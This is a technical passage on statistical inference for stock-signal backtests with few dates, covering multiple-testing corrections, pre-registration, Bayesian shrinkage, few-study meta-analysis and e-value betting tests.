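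The 1,726 strategies came from only ten institutions, so the significance of these results is less certain than it would be if the strategies were independent. Liu's main standard errors treat them as independent, even when the same bank designed them. As a check, Liu ran a wild cluster bootstrap, clustered by institution, with six-point weights. The link between backtested and live twelve-month returns remained significant (p = 0.011). A high backtested return also predicted a larger decline (p < 0.001), but this is weaker evidence because the decline is the live return minus the backtested one, so the link would appear even if both returns were noise.

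The institutions contributed between 20 and 392 strategies each, and Liu advises caution about inference from ten clusters. The bootstrap tested only the regression coefficients, not the average declines. About two-thirds of the launches were from 2019 to 2024, so a few market episodes could have affected strategies from all ten institutions.

### Hidden trials

An analyst with one signal can still run many tests. Suppose the analyst can choose among three reasonable horizons, twelve starting months and three kinds of score, and can use all five dates or leave one out. That makes 3 × 12 × 3 × 6, or 648, versions of the same test. Most are closely related, but their results can differ enough to matter. In the running example, leaving out the 2023 cutoff date lowers the p-value from 0.065 to 0.025.

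These choices count even if the analyst computes only one version, because the p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

Bailey and colleagues show that such choices can make a trading rule look profitable even on random prices. They generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss that triggers a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations was to buy on the eleventh business day of the month and hold for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search put the chance of a true ratio below zero at less than 1 percent.

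Published studies often test a signal without accounting for the search that produced it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of language models that trade and found that none corrected for multiple trials. The study of one system, FinMem, chose the risk setting with the highest return during the test period. It also reported five repeated runs, but as Xu and colleagues point out, repeated runs measure the model's randomness and don't correct for choosing the setting.

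If the analyst lists all defensible versions, flipping signs jointly can correct for the choice among them. Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, developed such a method for clustered data. It lets a researcher pick a version after seeing all the results. They applied it to 48 models of disability among older Italians, in which the estimated effect of chronic illness ranged from harmful to apparently protective. Their proof requires many clusters, and their simulations used 20 to 40, so neither shows that the method works with five dates.

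### Strict correction or fewer candidates

The case for a strict correction is that an investor who trades the best of 20 useless signals will pay trading costs for nothing, and the winning score will exaggerate the likely profit. All 16 of Gençay's uncorrected searches reported a winning strategy, compared with one of the 37 corrected searches. In every group of searches, the confidence interval for the chosen strategies' later Sharpe ratio included zero.

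Critics of strict correction reply that it discards almost every true signal. With five dates, correcting for 20 signals cuts the power to detect a standardized effect of 0.5 from 14 percent to 0.9 percent. Even for an effect of 1.7, power falls from 80 percent to 16 percent. Gençay's results can't resolve this dispute, because a threshold that rejects nearly every strategy would also reject good ones.

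The next table shows the average result of testing 20 independent signals on five dates.

| Real signals among the 20 | Level | Real signals that pass | Useless signals that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, with an effect of 1.0 | 5% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 67% |
| Four, with an effect of 1.0 | 0.25% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 80% |
| One, with an effect of 0.5 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.95 | 13% |
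| One, with an effect of 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.009 | 0.048 | 16% |

With the correction, useless signals rarely pass. But it reduces the pass rate of real signals almost as much, so a signal that passes is only slightly more likely to be real. The share of candidates that were plausible to begin with matters more, and experts disagree about that. Liu's review cites a 2016 paper by Campbell Harvey and coauthors, who argued that so many stock signals had been published that the usual thresholds had become unreliable. It also cites a 2023 study of 153 signals in 93 countries, which found that most held up.

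With few dates, the analyst gains more by testing fewer candidates than by choosing a better correction. If the analyst names one signal, horizon, starting month, score and test before seeing any results, the threshold returns to 2.78. The analyst also has to set the rules for excluding dates in advance. Gençay fixed the entire protocol in a dated document before the first run and used automated tests to check that the settings hadn't changed.

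Another option is to choose the signal using early dates and reserve later ones for testing it. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulated researchers who picked the best of many useless strategies. The winner's score on the search data grew with the number of strategies tried. On later data, the score's average absolute value stayed at about 0.80 standard errors, as expected for a single useless strategy.

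Suppose an analyst has ten dates and 20 independent signals, one of them real with an effect of 0.5. A Bonferroni-corrected *t*-test on all ten dates detects the real signal about 4 percent of the time. The analyst could instead pick the signal with the highest average on the first five dates, then run a one-sided test on it using the last five. This method picks the real signal about 26 percent of the time, and the test then detects it 24 percent of the time, so the overall detection rate is 6 percent. An analyst who had named the real signal in advance would detect it 29 percent of the time using all ten dates. The analyst would need a good reason to prefer that signal, because naming one at random would detect the real signal less than 2 percent of the time.

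Held-out dates give a fair test only once. If an analyst sees a poor result, revises the signal and tests it again on the same dates, those dates have become part of the search for a signal. Bailey and colleagues also doubt that a researcher with access to the full data can credibly claim to have held some back. They praise David Leinweber and a coauthor, who presented a strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later. For a signal with a one-year horizon, this approach yields one new score a year.

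## Weighing evidence too thin for a significance test

An investor may have to decide whether to trade a signal before anyone can show that it is significant at the 5 percent level. Bayesian statistics lets the investor combine the five scores with knowledge of similar signals. Medical statisticians often have only two or three trials of a treatment, and their methods for pooling trials also apply to dates. An analyst who can wait for new outcomes can instead treat each one as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis and accumulate the winnings.

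### Shrinking the average toward zero

Most signals are weak, so an average of 0.04 over five years is probably partly luck. A *prior distribution* describes how plausible each value of the true mean is before the analyst sees the scores. For example, a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between about −0.04 and 0.04.

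If the analyst treats the standard error of 0.0158 as known, Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the data into a normal *posterior distribution*. Its mean is the observed average multiplied by

*B* = prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

Here *B* is 0.00040/(0.00040 + 0.00025), or 0.62, which shrinks the average from 0.04 to 0.025. The posterior standard deviation is √*B* × 0.0158, or 0.012. For each of three priors, the table shows the results, including the probability that the mean exceeds 0.02, the level assumed earlier to cover trading costs.

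| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Probability that the mean is positive | Probability that it exceeds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

An investor whose profit is proportional to the mean correlation minus 0.02 should trade if the posterior mean is above 0.02, and doesn't need a significance level to decide. But the investor would trade with a prior standard deviation of 0.02 and not with 0.01, and five scores are too few to tell which prior is better. The prior has to come from the record of similar signals, and published records probably overstate how strong those signals are because researchers tend to publish successes.

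The 0.98 is only the probability that the signal's true mean is positive, because under a normal prior every signal has at least a little information, positive or negative. Suppose instead that some signals are worthless, with a true mean of exactly zero, and the rest follow the normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.02. An average of 0.04 is 4.4 times as likely for a signal with information as for a worthless one. The probability that this signal has information is then 82 percent if half of all candidates are worthless, and 19 percent if 19 out of 20 are.

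### Uncertain variation between dates

Treating the standard error of 0.0158 as known assumes that the scores vary only because of firm-level noise. If common shocks with a standard deviation of *τ* also affect the scores, each score's variance rises from 0.035² to 0.035² + *τ*², and the average is less precise.

The five scores contain little information about *τ*, so the answer depends heavily on the prior for *τ*. With the 0.02 prior for the mean, the scores are only about twice as probable if *τ* is zero as if it is 0.05. Twenty scores with the same average and spread would be nearly 50 times as probable if *τ* is zero. The next table changes only the prior for *τ*. A half-normal prior is the positive half of a normal distribution centered on zero, so it favors small values.

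| Prior for *τ* | Posterior mean | Probability that the mean is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.95 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.91 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.88 |
| Log-normal, median 0.10, 95 percent between 0.055 and 0.18 | 0.009 | 0.69 |

The last prior roughly matches the stock signals collected by Zhang and colleagues, whose scores had standard deviations of 0.067 to 0.19. An analyst who thinks this signal resembles those should conclude that the five years were unusually calm and that the average of 0.04 is weak evidence. An analyst with reason to think the signal is unusually steady, for example because it is neutral to industries and other known factors, can justify using a prior from an earlier row.

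Student's *t* has the same problem. It gives the same results as a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all values of the mean, and all values of the logarithm of the scores' standard deviation, as equally plausible. That analysis gives a probability of 0.97 that the mean is positive, but it doesn't account for what is known about stock selection, where mean correlations of 0.5 don't occur and standard deviations near 0.10 are common.

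### Treating dates as studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, and an analyst can treat each date as a study. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies*, describe three models that differ in what they assume about the true effects:

| Model | True effects | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | The same in every study | The shared effect |
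| Fixed effects | Different in each study | Only the studies analyzed |
| Random effects | Randomly drawn from a distribution | The average of that distribution |

When applied to dates, the fixed-effects model tests the observed-average null, and the random-effects model tests the long-run null. In the running example, the common-effect and fixed-effects models both give a p-value of 0.011.

The standard random-effects method, named after DerSimonian and Laird, first estimates *τ*². It gives study *i* a weight *w*ᵢ equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, and computes

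*Q* = the sum of *w*ᵢ·(*y*ᵢ − weighted average)²

If the *k* studies differ only by sampling noise, *Q* should be about *k* − 1. The method attributes any excess to *τ*², and sets *τ*² to zero if there is none. It then recomputes the weights as 1/(squared standard error + *τ*²) and uses the normal distribution as if *τ*² were known. In the running example, *Q* is 0.0050/0.00125 = 4, which equals *k* − 1, so the estimate of *τ*² is zero and the p-value is again 0.011.

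An estimate of zero does not show that *τ* is zero. In the running example, the 95 percent confidence interval for *τ* extends to 0.095, at which common shocks would cause 88 percent of the scores' variance. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) gives a similar example with three studies of a gene variant in childhood arthritis. The estimate was zero, but the interval included values at which differences between studies would account for 90 percent of the variance.

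The *Hartung-Knapp correction* allows for this uncertainty. It estimates the variance of the weighted average *m* from the spread of the results:

the sum of *w*ᵢ·(*y*ᵢ − *m*)² / [(*k* − 1) × the sum of *w*ᵢ]

It then uses Student's *t* distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With equal weights, this is the Fama-MacBeth test, so the running example has a p-value of 0.065.

*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) compared the two methods in simulated meta-analyses of a treatment with no average effect. The table shows the range of false rejection rates at the 5 percent level when true differences between studies caused 25 to 90 percent of the variance. In the columns headed "one large", one study was ten times as large as each of the others.

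| Studies | DerSimonian-Laird, equal sizes | DerSimonian-Laird, one large | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, one large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9–17.5% | 13.7–22.1% | 4.7–5.6% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 5 | 5.7–12.7% | 11.6–14.5% | 4.7–5.5% | 5.3–9.9% |
| 10 | 5.6–8.8% | 8.5–10% | 4.8–5.6% | 5.3–8.8% |
| 20 | 5.6–6.6% | 6.9–7.8% | 4.6–5.3% | 4.9–7.2% |

The choice of method often matters. IntHout and colleagues reanalyzed 689 medical meta-analyses. The DerSimonian-Laird method gave 315 significant results, but a quarter of these were not significant with the correction. In one meta-analysis of five trials of zinc for the common cold, the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

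When dates differ in size, random-effects weights fall between those of a pooled regression and those of a simple average. In the earlier variation where the first date has 4,000 firms, that date gets 56 percent of the weight in the pooled regression, 20 percent in a simple average, and 35 percent with random effects, which estimates *τ* at 0.025. The random-effects average is 0.048, with a p-value of 0.006 from DerSimonian-Laird and 0.043 from Hartung-Knapp. But the weights depend on an estimate of *τ* from five scores, and the simulations show that Hartung-Knapp can reject too often when one study is large.

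The correction can also produce an interval that is much too narrow when the results happen to agree closely. Röver and colleagues recommend a modified version that never lets the variance fall below the value implied by the estimated *τ*² and the studies' own standard errors. For cutoff dates, this keeps the standard deviation used in the test from falling below the level expected from firm-level noise. When the analyst left out the 2023 cutoff date, the other four scores had a standard deviation of only 0.025, and the p-value fell to 0.025. The modified version uses the 0.035 expected from firm-level noise and gives a p-value of 0.059. When studies are few, however, it rejects true nulls less often than intended, which reduces its power.

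Power is already low without the modification. Bender and colleagues point out that the Hartung-Knapp method can combine two significant studies with effects in the same direction and produce a non-significant result. For example, rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.14 at two dates with 800 firms are each highly significant, but the method gives them a combined p-value of 0.11. For high-quality trials, Bender and colleagues would still accept two significant results in the same direction as proof of a benefit, though not as a measure of its size.

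That advice does not carry over to dates. Common shocks can make a worthless signal significant at two dates. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.10, both dates will be significant in the same direction 13 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent without shocks. Common shocks are also the main objection to treating dates as studies, because a random-effects model assumes that the true effects are independent draws from one distribution, and consecutive years may fall in the same boom.

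Bender and colleagues consider Bayesian priors for *τ* promising when studies are few, but warn that the choice of prior can substantially affect the results. Medical researchers can base the prior on thousands of earlier meta-analyses. They have suggested half-normal priors with scales of 0.5 and 1 for some settings, but common shocks of that size would be implausibly large for rank correlations. To set a prior the same way, an analyst testing a stock signal would need date-level scores from many other signals.

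### Bets against the null hypothesis

Suppose an analyst starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets at even odds that the next date-level score will be positive. Under the null hypothesis that positive and negative scores are equally likely, the bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1, however the analyst varies the stakes. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null. The final capital is an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true.

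If the analyst stakes 60 percent of the capital at each date, a positive score multiplies the capital by 1.6 and a negative one multiplies it by 0.4. The running example has four positive scores and one negative, so the capital ends at

1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 × 1.6 = 2.6

Staking everything at every date would have multiplied the initial capital by 32 if all five scores had been positive, but the negative score in the fourth year would have left nothing. Although the stake has to be set before each outcome, 60 percent can be identified as the best constant stake only after seeing four successes in five. Splitting the initial capital evenly among all constant stakes from 0 to 100 percent requires no hindsight and multiplies it by 1.9.

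By Markov's inequality, an e-value has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20 under the null, so rejecting the null at 20 or above is a test at the 5 percent level. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses a verbal scale from earlier work, in which values from 1 to 3.16 are poor evidence, values from 3.16 to 10 are substantial and values from 10 to 31.6 are strong. An e-value of 2.6 is poor evidence on this scale.

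The analyst can keep betting as new scores arrive, check the capital every year and stop at any time. This is valid because, by Ville's inequality, capital starting at 1 in a sequence of fair bets has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20. An ordinary test loses its guarantee under such checking. In simulations by Henzi and Ziegel, a *t*-test at the 5 percent level rejected a true null 12 percent of the time when the analyst could stop after 150, 300, 450 or 600 observations. Ville's guarantee does not cover the scores used to select the signal, so if the analyst chose it because of its scores from the first five dates, the capital should start again at 1 on the next date.

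The main objection is low power. A signal with a standardized effect of 0.5 has a positive score in 69 percent of years. Even with the best constant stake, the capital would typically take about 40 years to reach 20 times its starting value. An analyst who knew that the scores were normal, and knew their mean and standard deviation, could also use the size of each score when betting, which would typically shorten the time to about 24 years.

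Betting on signs also tests the wrong null hypothesis if scores are skewed. The signal that fails in crisis years has a long-run average of zero but is positive about 70 percent of the time, so a bet on positive signs would tend to grow indefinitely. To test the average, the analyst can multiply the capital by 1 + *c*·score at each date. The expected multiplier is at most 1 whenever the expected score is zero or negative, whatever the distribution. A rank correlation can be as low as −1, so the capital could become negative if *c* exceeded 1. With *c* = 1, the capital in the running example reaches only 1.21, and at that rate it would take nearly 80 years to reach 20. If the analyst could rule out scores below −0.25, *c* could be 4 and the capital would reach 2.04.

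### Comparing forecasters over time

Henzi and Ziegel designed this kind of bet for two forecasters who give probabilities for yes-or-no events. They proved that for any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, a bet exists that is fair or unfavorable exactly when the first forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the second's, and they derived the form of every such bet. Suppose the first forecast is 0.5 and the second is 0.7. Under the Brier score, the second has the better expected score only if the true probability is above the midpoint, 0.6. A bettor who trusts the second forecast ends up with 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, times their capital if the event happens and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, times their capital if it does not. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair.

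If each outcome is known before the next forecast, the analyst can multiply the results. The resulting test is valid in any finite sample and needs no assumption about how the events or forecasts arise. It largely agreed with conventional tests in a comparison of rain forecasts at four European airports, but that comparison used ten years of data, with more than a thousand days at each airport.

The analyst cannot validly multiply the e-values of 1,000 questions that share a cutoff date, because one election may determine many of the answers. The analyst can instead average them, since an average of e-values is always an e-value, and then multiply the averages from separate dates. But if every question has forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, as above, each date can multiply the capital by at most 1.17, and five dates by at most 2.2, even if every event happens.

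The null hypothesis in Henzi and Ziegel's test is that the first forecaster is at least as good as the second at *every* time, so rejecting it shows only that the second was better at some time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with a forecaster who is slightly better than another on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test would reject the null that this forecaster is never better, even though the other is the better choice.

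Choe and Ramdas therefore test which forecaster has been better *on average*. They construct a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each date, with at least a 95 percent chance that every interval contains the true average difference in scores up to its date. This is the average of the differences expected just before each outcome. The method requires bounded scores but not stationarity. The intervals account for the different shocks that could have occurred on those dates, but they don't cover future dates, when conditions may differ.

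They compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games and found that the odds were more accurate on average, but they could conclude this from their intervals only after about 10,000 games. With five dates, the method is almost useless. For scores between −1 and 1, their simplest interval is ±1.36 even when tuned to be narrowest at the fifth date, so it includes every possible average.

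### Bets that overlap

An analyst can multiply the payoffs of successive bets only if each bet is settled before the next one begins. Suppose two forecasts depend on the same coin toss, and the analyst stakes everything on heads for both. Each bet is fair, with a multiplier of 2 or 0. But the product of the two multipliers is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2 instead of the 1 expected from fair bets. Monthly cutoff dates with a one-year horizon cause a milder version of this problem, because eleven earlier bets are still open when the analyst places a new one.

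*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values to check whether forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. For a horizon of *h* periods, it splits the forecasts into *h* sequences so that forecast periods within a sequence don't overlap, multiplies the e-values within each sequence and averages the products. The running example's 60 monthly cutoffs give twelve sequences of five bets, one for each starting month. The average can't exceed the largest of the twelve products, so using monthly cutoffs doesn't let the capital compound more than five times.

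The average is a valid e-value at a date fixed in advance, but Ville's inequality no longer applies to it directly. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) explain in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* that each sequence is a fair game only relative to its own, less frequently updated information. Choe and Ramdas (2024) show in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that an analyst must adjust evidence built on different information sets before averaging it in order to still be able to stop at any time.

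One fix averages the highest capital that each sequence has reached and raises the threshold by a factor of 2.718 × ln(*h*). For a twelve-month horizon (*h* = 12), the threshold rises from 20 to 135. Henzi and Ziegel instead reject only if the capital would stay above 20 however the open bets turned out. In their simulations, the loss of power compared with a conventional test was larger for forecasts two or three periods ahead than for forecasts one period ahead. Choe and Ramdas describe finding a tight confidence sequence for overlapping forecasts as an open problem.

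Grob and colleagues applied e-values to monthly inflation forecasts up to a year ahead and found that failures were concentrated in episodes such as the 2008 financial crisis. Full-sample tests missed some of them. Grob and colleagues had long monthly series, but an analyst with a one-year horizon and only a few years of data can avoid the higher threshold by betting once a year, in a month chosen in advance. This loses little information if the ranking of firms hardly changes from month to month.
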